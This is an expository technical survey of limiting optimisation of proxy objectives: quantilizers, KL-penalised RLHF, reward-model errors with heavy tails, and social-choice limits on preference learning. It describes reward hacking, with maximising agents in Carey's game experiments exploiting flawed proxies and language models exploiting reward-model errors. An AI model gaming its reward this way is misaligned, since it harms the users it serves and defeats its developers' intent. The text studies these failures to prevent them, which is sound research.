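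They also looked at proxies that assign the right value to nearly every state. In one example, two trains approach a junction, and a program can send each one straight or make it turn. The operators assign a value of 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, which makes them crash. A proxy can match all of these values except the last, which it puts at 1. A program that maximises this proxy will crash the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still lead to the worst one.

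These theorems show that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues point out. The proxies in the proofs are also rather contrived.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked instead how much information a proxy must contain before it is safe to maximise. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the principal wants. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. The first coin lands heads with a probability equal to the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. The second lands heads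 with a probability slightly above the average value an agent would achieve by maximising a reward function unrelated to what the principal wants.

If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic figures are far larger. For a program that writes and runs a company's software, they think describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and the designers might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes form clusters with equal values. How worrying the result is therefore depends on how well an agent can generalise from what it has learned about the principal's wishes.

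Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designers can provide, some combination of proxy and restraint lets the agent do better, on average, than the best policy chosen in complete ignorance. The only condition is that the policies tied for best in that state of ignorance sometimes differ in true value. The name refers to the fact that too much optimisation leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing. The law doesn't specify how much restraint is right.

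### Quantilizers

One way to restrain an agent is to keep it close to behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarised the idea in a short announcement, *New paper*.

A quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution. It might give each action the probability that a human would take it. P(a) is the base probability of action a, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The agent ranks all actions by proxy utility and selects from the top until the base probabilities of the selected actions add up to q. If the last action selected would take the total above q, the agent counts only the part of its probability that fits. It then picks one of the selected actions at random, in proportion to their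 counted probabilities.

The quantilizer therefore picks each action above the cut-off with probability P(a)/q and never picks one below it. With q = 0.01, it behaves like a human on the best 1% of occasions, as measured by the proxy. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, its choice tends towards the best action that the base distribution ever takes. A designer can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by sampling 10,000 actions from the base distribution, ranking them by the proxy, and picking one of the top 100 at random.

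Suppose now that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the proxy does not count. Nobody needs to know what it is. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Since Q(a) is at most P(a)/q for every action,

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) · c(a)

≤ Σ (P(a)/q) · c(a)

= (1/q) · expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

A 0.01-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 100 times that of the people whose actions it draws on. In the railway example, suppose human operators crash the trains once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly ranks a crash first. A maximiser would crash them every time. A 0.01-quantilizer would crash them once in 10,000 times, exactly 100 times as often as the operators.

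No agent with the same guarantee as a quantilizer can have a higher expected proxy utility. The guarantee is that the agent's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution P, whatever the hidden cost is. An agent with this guarantee cannot pick any action a with a probability above P(a)/q, because a hidden cost that fell entirely on a would then break the guarantee. A quantilizer gets the most expected proxy utility within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

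The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the operators crashed the trains one time in 50, a 0.01-quantilizer with the same faulty proxy would crash them every time.

### How much proxy utility a quantilizer gives up

The proof above limits the harm. A bound on the loss of proxy utility is also easy to derive. Suppose that utilities are never negative, and that the best action has utility u* and base probability p. If p is at least q, the quantilizer always picks the best action and loses nothing. If p is below q, it picks that action with probability p/q, so its expected utility is at least (p/q) · u*. Therefore

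cost ratio ≤ q/p.

The ratio equals q/p when every other action has zero utility. With q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the quantilizer picks the best action once in 10,000 times, and the ratio can be as high as 10,000. The ratio grows without bound as p goes to zero. If the base distribution gives the best action zero probability, the quantilizer will never pick it, whatever the value of q. This is a serious limitation when the designers want something that no human would think of.

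The limit on hidden cost is 1/q and the limit on the cost ratio is q/p, so their product is 1/p for any q. The table shows this for p = one in a million.

| q | Hidden cost, as a multiple of the base distribution's | Highest possible cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

In practice the loss may be much smaller, because the other actions near the top usually have some utility too. Let t be the proxy utility at the cut-off. The quantilizer never picks an action with proxy utility below t, so the ratio is also at most u*/t, as for an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. If a delivery company's best plan delivers 100 parcels and the best 1% of its dispatchers' plans all deliver at least 90, the ratio for a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100/90, or about 1.11, however rare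 the best plan is. The loss is large only when the best action is both very rare and far better than everything else in the top 1%. Designers might also want to check such an action for a mistake in the proxy.

### Quantilizing, maximising or imitating

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked which kind of agent guarantees the most true utility. Carey writes true utility as the sum of the proxy and a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will mostly respect it when demonstrating the task.

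Consider first the case where the hidden part is never positive, so that the proxy can only overstate true utility. The bound on hidden cost then gives

expected true utility ≥ expected proxy utility of the quantilizer − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term but also increases the amount subtracted from it. Suppose the proxy utility of the base distribution's actions is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k = 0.5. The top fraction q of these actions has an average proxy utility of 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q.

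| q | Expected proxy utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice is q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 adds 4.5 to the expected proxy utility but reduces the guarantee by 40.5. A maximiser has no guarantee here, since it might choose an action so rare that even an enormous hidden harm would barely affect the average. If k were 50 or more, imitation would be best.

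The same problem affects some agents that compromise between proxy utility and similarity to human behaviour, such as one that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of the two. When actions form a continuous range, each has a base probability of zero, and Carey shows that any agent that settles on one of them can have an unlimited hidden cost. The quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choices over many actions.

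If the hidden part can be positive, up to a limit c, quantilizing is still best, but the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 1 and q = 0.1, the further drop is 9 units. It falls further because hidden gains on some actions can mask hidden losses on others when the designers look only at the average.

If there is no limit on how good the hidden part can be, a quantilizer loses its guarantee. Suppose people choose action A half the time and action B the other half, and the proxy rates A slightly higher. A 0.5-quantilizer then always picks A. If the hidden part is minus a million for A and plus a million for B, it averages zero under the base distribution, but the quantilizer loses a million every time. Carey proved that only exact imitation has any guarantee without such a limit.

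When hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes from one of the two extremes.

| Hidden part of true utility | Agent with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | Its expected proxy utility − k/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Maximiser or imitator | Highest proxy utility − c, or the base distribution's expected proxy utility − k, whichever is larger |
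| No limit either way | Imitator | The base distribution's expected proxy utility − k |

It isn't obvious which row describes the real world. Ordinary actions may have huge long-run effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out across everything people do. A quantilizer might keep most of the bad effects and few of the good ones. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of Taylor's proposal. For a narrow task with short-lived effects, the first row is more plausible.

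### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games. In each, the agent's proxy differed from the score that actually mattered.

| Game | Proxy | True score | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Minus 1 for each step before the car reaches the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Time spent upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
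| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for the time the ball is trapped between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games, and Carey and a student volunteer spent about four hours on the Hopper demonstrations. The pinball games came from a public dataset. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to imitate those. Another network imitated all the demonstrations, and a standard reinforcement learning agent maximised the proxy. Carey trained each imitator and quantilizer five times from different random starting points.

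The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three games. The car parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. The robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true scores than the maximisers in each game.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the network that learned from the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than the imitator, but those that learned from larger shares did about as well as it did. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The pinball result is odd, because pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The hidden part there is never positive, since trapping the ball can only reduce the true score.

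One reason may be a lack of data, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 games in Hopper but only about four in pinball. Carey also notes that the networks only approximate the quantilizer in the theorems, and that they learn from samples of the base distribution rather than the distribution itself. The experiments are therefore a fairly weak test of the theory, but they do show that imitating good demonstrations avoids the worst exploits of a faulty proxy.

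### Many decisions in a row

An agent that quantilizes each of many decisions separately may end up far from the base distribution. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are always above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair only once in 64 times, so if the hidden cost falls on those pairs, it can be 64 times as high as under the base distribution. The agent could instead quantilize over pairs by picking at random from the eighth of all pairs with the highest sums, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. The hidden cost is then at most 8 times as high, but the agent earns about 1.67 on average instead of 1.875.

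In general, N separate decisions can multiply the hidden cost by up to (1/q)^N. The factor stays at 1/q if the hidden cost of the whole sequence is the sum of a cost for each decision, but that assumption isn't safe in every setting. For example, a trading program might either buy or sell one share every minute. People do each about half of the time, so no single trade is unusual. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as software, the program could write any software, one ordinary trade at a time. Judged trade by trade, its hidden cost looks at most twice as high as that of random trading, but a record of a million trades could make it 2^1,000,000 times as high.

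Researchers have extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes, the model of step-by-step action used above for limits on harm. The hidden cost is now an unknown penalty for each state, which the agent incurs whenever it is there. Let z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and let z₀(s) be the same share for a trusted base policy. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

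expected reward − η · (largest value of z(s)/z₀(s) over all states),

where η is the most that the hidden penalties could cost the base policy on average.

The ratio z(s)/z₀(s) plays the same role as Q(a)/P(a) in a single decision. If trusted drivers spend 2% of their time on motorways and the agent spends 30%, the ratio is 15. In the worst case, all the hidden penalties are for motorway driving, and the agent incurs 15 times the drivers' total penalty. If the trusted drivers never enter some state, the ratio for that state is infinite unless the agent never enters it either.

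A policy for this agent is not much harder to compute than one for an ordinary maximiser. When the model has finitely many states and actions and discounts the future at a constant rate, a linear program finds the best guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Some best policy depends only on the current state, as with an ordinary maximiser, but this agent may have to randomise, which an ordinary maximiser never needs to do.

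The extension still assumes that penalties add up over the states the agent visits. The trading program would break that assumption unless each state included the full record of past trades. Including that record would create so many states that the ratio could again be as high as 2^1,000,000.

### Objections and replies

Even for a single decision, a quantilizer can fail in several ways. If q is too large, most of the actions it picks from are mediocre, and it achieves little. If q is too small, all of them may be actions that exploit the proxy. If the only way to score well on the proxy is to do something harmful, no value of q will work, because the fault is in the proxy itself. To avoid the first two failures, designers have to choose q well without being able to see the harm that the proxy misses. In the numerical example above, they would need a fair estimate of k to choose q = 0.1.

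The agent could instead pick at random from the actions whose proxy utility is within, say, 10% of the best. This rules out mediocre actions and keeps the cost ratio at or below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, but it removes the limit on hidden cost. If those actions have a total base probability of one in a million, the hidden cost may be a million times that of the base distribution.

Designers can make either method safer by setting an easy task and capping the reward. For example, they could ask the agent for a single paperclip, leave wire and pliers within reach, and give no extra credit for a second paperclip. The designers know at least one safe way to earn the full reward, and there are probably many similar ones, so most of the top-ranked actions should be harmless. A capped reward also limits what the agent can achieve.

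A more radical criticism is that a quantilizer is just a maximiser with a limit on the length of its plans. Suppose q = 2^(−n), so n is about 7 for q = 0.01 and about 20 for one in a million. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, any plan that takes n bits to describe has a base probability of roughly 2^(−n). The top fraction that a quantilizer picks from will then include the best such plan, or something at least as good, give or take a constant number of bits. Conversely, a maximiser could use a standard random number generator to list sample plans from the base distribution. A list a few times 2^n plans long would almost certainly include one in the top fraction q, and the maximiser could specify that plan by its position on the list, which takes only about n bits. The two agents should therefore score about equally well on any objective. Since limiting the length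 of a maximiser's output doesn't seem to make it safe, critics conclude that quantilizing won't either.

However, this argument concerns how well the agents score on the objective, while the case for quantilizers rests on harm that the objective doesn't measure. A maximiser limited to short plans chooses the same plan every time, so if that plan is harmful, the harm is certain. A quantilizer picks that plan with probability at most P(a)/q. The first half of the argument also needs a base distribution that favours short descriptions. A distribution based on human behaviour need not favour them, and may give a short but destructive computer program almost no probability. The criticism is much stronger against a base distribution of random programs, which nobody has much reason to trust.

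People also worry that an agent that doesn't maximise might build one that does. An agent that accepts any result above a threshold could pass it by building a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base distribution gives it a low probability. The bound on hidden cost implies that if the people whose actions make up the base distribution would hand the task to a maximiser once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 times, even if the proxy ranks that action above all others.

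## A language model penalised for departing from its reference model

Developers of language models also try to keep an agent close to behaviour they trust. They usually penalise the model more the further it moves from its starting point, whereas a quantilizer has a hard limit on how much likelier any action can become.

### Training with a KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a reference model that writes fluent text. They repeatedly show people two answers and ask which is better, then use the choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to give answers with high scores.

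The reward is a proxy objective, and it can mislead even if it is accurate on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training moves the language model towards high-scoring answers, some of which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with this penalty than without it.

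Write π₀ for the reference model and π for the trained one. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

average reward of π − λ · KL(π, π₀),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers y and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ rarely gives.

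The best model by this standard has a simple formula:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective. The penalised score of any model π then equals λ log Z − λ · KL(π, π_λ). KL divergence is never negative, so the score is highest when π is π_λ.

Suppose that 1% of the time the reference model gives a good answer with reward 1, and otherwise it gives an ordinary answer with reward 0. With λ = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of the good answer by e^5, or about 148, so the trained model gives it about 60% of the time.

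### How much reward the penalty costs

Let r* be the highest reward of any answer, p the probability of that answer under the reference model, and R the trained model's average reward. A model that always gave the best answer would have a KL divergence of log(1/p). With KL divergence in place of harm, the earlier bound for a penalty limits the loss to λ times the divergence avoided:

r* − R ≤ λ · (log(1/p) − KL(π_λ, π₀)) ≤ λ log(1/p).

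With λ = 0.1 and p = e^(−20), or about two in a billion, the model loses at most 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of reward. The bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it would rise by only 0.23 if the best answer were ten times rarer. If several answers share the highest reward, p can be their total probability.

Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, though, because its probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If each word of a 200-word answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about e^(−21), and the bound is 2.1. For a 2,000-word answer with the same probability per word, the bound is 21.

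The cost ratio has no such limit. In the table, λ = 0.1, p = e^(−20) and every other answer has a reward of zero.

| Reward of the best answer | How often the trained model gives it | Additive loss | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 22,027 |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 1.49 | 149 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.02 | 1.007 |
| 3 | 99.995% | 0.0001 | 1.00005 |

The model almost never gives the best answer when that answer's reward is well below λ log(1/p), and almost always gives it when the reward is well above that value. In the first row, the ratio grows without limit as p shrinks, but the additive loss never exceeds 1.

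### The most that training can gain

The maximum reward is often unknown, so developers usually measure how much a model has gained over its reference model. At Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact expression for the largest possible gain at a given λ. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_λ gives

r(y) = λ log(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z.

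Averaged over the trained model's answers, the right side is λ · KL(π_λ, π₀) + λ log Z. Averaged over the reference model's answers, it is −λ · KL(π₀, π_λ) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

gain in reward = λ · (KL(π_λ, π₀) + KL(π₀, π_λ)).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example with λ = 0.2, the two KL divergences are about 2.09 and 0.86, so the gain is 0.2 × 2.95 = 0.59. This matches the rise in the good answer's probability from 1% to 60%. Earlier work had only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. That bound required an assumption about how rewards are distributed.

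Developers can estimate the gain before training. They sample answers from the reference model, score them, and average the scores, weighting each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is its score. The estimated gain is this average minus the unweighted average. Fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of λ require more because a few high-scoring answers dominate the weighted average.

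Monteiro Paes and colleagues used such estimates to judge four methods. Best-of-N sampling leaves the reference model unchanged, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the model according to the scores of its own answers. DPO trains the model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. In one task, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B answered prompts from the BeaverTails dataset that were designed to elicit harmful content. In the other, the smaller Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gain in reward within the range of KL divergence the researchers studied, which went up to 9.14 for safety and 7.96 for summaries.

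| Method | Gain on safety | Gain on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N achieved at least 98% of the possible gain on both tasks, but at the highest KL divergences it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to approach the limit, which is impractical in a deployed product. GRPO achieved 77% on safety and 73% on summaries, and DPO achieved 61% and 56%. The PPO figure for summaries comes from a noisy run.

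The shortfall of the other methods is separate from the loss the penalty causes. As with any penalty, if training stops short of the best penalised score, the bound rises by the difference.

Sometimes the loss from the penalty itself is infinite. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The trained model's rewards follow the same distribution, shifted up by σ²/λ, and its KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2λ²). With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the mean reward rises by 10 and the divergence is 50. A normal distribution has no maximum, so an agent without the penalty could gain any amount, and both the additive loss and the cost ratio are infinite. A real model with a length limit has finitely many answers, so its maximum reward is finite, but the best answer may be so rare that the bound is useless.

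Comparing the penalised model with others equally close to the reference model is more informative. No model with a KL divergence of 50 from it can gain more than 10 here, so the penalised model loses nothing by that standard.

### When the reward model is wrong

All these results measure reward, which may differ from utility, here meaning what people want. Suppose there is a third answer with probability one in a million under the reference model. Its utility is −1, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 2. The good answer still has probability 1% and a reward and utility of 1, and the ordinary answer has a reward and utility of 0.

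| λ | Good answer | Harmful answer | Average reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0007% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.005% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 59.5% | 0.9% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 31.2% | 68.7% | 1.69 | −0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.002% | 99.998% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

As λ falls, the average reward keeps rising, but utility rises and then collapses. Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a helpful model into a harmful one.

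The collapse is abrupt because the formula exponentiates the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by δ, training multiplies that answer's odds against a correctly rated one by an extra e^(δ/λ). For δ = 1, this factor is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the utility lost by training on the wrong reward, and it depends on the same exponential. They describe this loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/λ, but if utility is bounded, the growth must eventually stop, as the last rows of the table show.

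They also prove that the gap is at most a constant times the standard deviation of utility times the typical size of the error, both measured on the reference model's answers. If all rewards are between −1 and 1, the constant is at most e^(2/λ)/λ, which is about 109 for λ = 0.5 and about 5 billion for λ = 0.1. Utility can't fall by more than 2 on this scale, so the bound is informative only when the penalty is heavy or the errors are tiny.

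One remedy is to average several reward models. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the gap shrinks as 1/√n for n models. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the models share. Such mistakes can come from how developers collect comparisons. If people compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, the data don't show how the two groups rank against each other. The reward model can then overrate every refusal by the same amount, however large, and fit the data equally well. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes one under which an answer's probability rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially.

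### Errors with heavy tails

The penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

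For example, suppose that the reference model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. A new model usually behaves like the reference model, but with probability 10/t, for some large number t, it gives one of the answers with a reward above t. Those answers have an average reward of 2t, so the overall average rises by about 20. Raising their probability from 1/t² to 10/t adds roughly (10/t) · log(10t) to the KL divergence. The total divergence is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. Replacing 10 with a larger number raises the reward further, and the divergence still vanishes as t grows. The penalised score therefore has no maximum at any λ. The formula for π_λ also fails, because Z is infinite.

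If the extreme rewards are errors, users gain nothing from this. With t at a million, the new model behaves like the reference model except on one occasion in 100,000, when it exploits an error in the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if utility itself has a light tail, the average utility of such models approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

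The result is much better with light tails. If the error and the utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the best penalised model grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. The example in the table above also violates it, because the harmful answer had the largest error and the lowest utility.

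They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model overrates. A language model that produced the best such string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so exploiting the string isn't worthwhile. The theorem shows only that some bad models score highly. Other models do too, and training might find those instead. Developers can rule out the bad ones by capping the reward.

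*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports less reassuring evidence from a later experiment, in which an attack on the reward model produced heavy-tailed rewards. With the KL penalty, a separate measure of answer quality rose sharply and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which increases more when a rare answer becomes much more common, that measure typically rose and then levelled off.

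### Users who disagree

So far each answer has had a single utility, but users often disagree about which answers are good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility RLHF can lose for this reason. Their measure, distortion, comes from voting theory and is close in form to the price of anarchy:

distortion = best average utility of any model within a KL limit / average utility of the trained model,

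in the worst case over all populations of users, reference models and KL limits. Both models must respect the same limit, so distortion leaves out the loss that the limit itself causes.

Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt with finitely many answers. Each user's utility for an answer is between 0 and 1, which settles the choice of zero. A user with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x to y with probability

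1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably choices follow utility. The number of comparisons grows without limit, so the loss doesn't come from a lack of data.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Suppose users choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, so that β is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. About 2.3% of users have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for every other answer. The rest have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for every other answer. The minority nearly always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time because it hardly cares. These effects cancel, so every comparison between two answers splits the votes evenly. A's average utility is 0.023 and that of any other answer is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34,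 but the votes don't distinguish A from the rest. With many answers, a method that has to guess will almost never pick A.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle detect the minority from patterns in individual users' choices. The limit of D still applies to any method that, given m answers, assigns a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses to every other answer.

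Nash learning from human feedback achieves D exactly. It treats training as a game between two copies of the model, both restricted to the same KL limit. Each copy proposes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a random user prefers its answer minus the probability that the user prefers the other copy's answer. The trained model is an equilibrium strategy of this game.

The proof has the same two steps as a smoothness proof. The game is symmetric and one copy's gain is the other's loss, so users prefer the equilibrium model's answers to those of any permitted model at least half the time. In particular, this is true against the model with the highest average utility. The second step relates votes to utility. For any utilities between 0 and 1,

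probability of preferring x to y − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)),

where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2)/β. Let x be an answer from the equilibrium model and y one from the best model, and average over answers and users. The left side is then at least zero, so the best model's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the equilibrium model's, and L/ℓ equals D.

Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most D² if developers draw the two answers in each comparison independently from the same distribution. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

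| β | How often users choose a perfect answer over a worthless one | Nash learning, any KL limit | RLHF without a KL limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantees worse, because a user who always picks the better answer never reveals how much better it is.

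With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Take three answers, A, B and C, and let β = 10. Nearly all users have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The other 0.02% have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for the rest. Suppose C appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as A or B, so A and B are almost always compared with C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of the 0.02% who prefer it, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference model almost never gives C, the KL limit prevents the trained model from giving it often, and the trained model gives B nearly every time. Its average utility is about 0.0002, whereas always giving A would achieve about 0.1. The distortion is about 500, compared with a guarantee of 5 for Nash learning.

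The distortion of RLHF is unbounded for every β if developers can correlate the two answers in each comparison instead of drawing them independently. The example with A, B and C also depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

In practice, developers use a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Nash learning keeps its guarantee if the trained model is compared only with models no further from the reference model than it is. Under this comparison, a method that always returned the reference model unchanged would have a distortion of 1, the best possible, however much utility it gave up.

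Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, split the gap between what a group's members would get from their individual favourites and what the best permitted policy gives the group into two parts, one due to disagreement within the group and the other due to the KL limit. Their training method lets the model answer different groups differently, and it guarantees a distortion of at most D for every group at once, up to sampling error, even if the groups overlap. When a group's members agree on a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

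A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. The simulated users always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β and an infinite D. The theory gives no bound in this case, but the losses were small.

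### Labellers who misreport their preferences

Labellers, the people who compare answers, may also try to steer the model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k labellers, each with their own reward function, and measure a trained model by the labellers' average utility. Suppose there are two labellers and two answers. Answer A is worth 1/2 to each labeller, while B is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. If both report honestly, training picks A, for a total utility of 1. But if the first labeller claims that A is worth nothing, A's reported total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so training picks B. The first labeller gains 1/4, but the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

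The cost ratio is only 4/3 here, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest labeller can make it arbitrarily large under an existing method that maximises average reported utility. The labeller does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Even with unlimited data, any strategyproof method has a worst-case cost ratio of at least k, and with utilities between 0 and 1 its average utility can fall short of the best by at least (k − 1)/k. The proof uses Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

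Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value one other answer at 0.99. Following any single labeller gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 9.9. Choosing between two fixed answers does no better if neither is the shared second choice.

If utilities are never negative, picking one of the k labellers at random and giving that person's favourite answer achieves the ratio of k. Each labeller gets their favourite with probability at least 1/k, so the expected total utility is at least 1/k of the best possible, and nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorships of this kind and rules that hold a separate vote on each issue.

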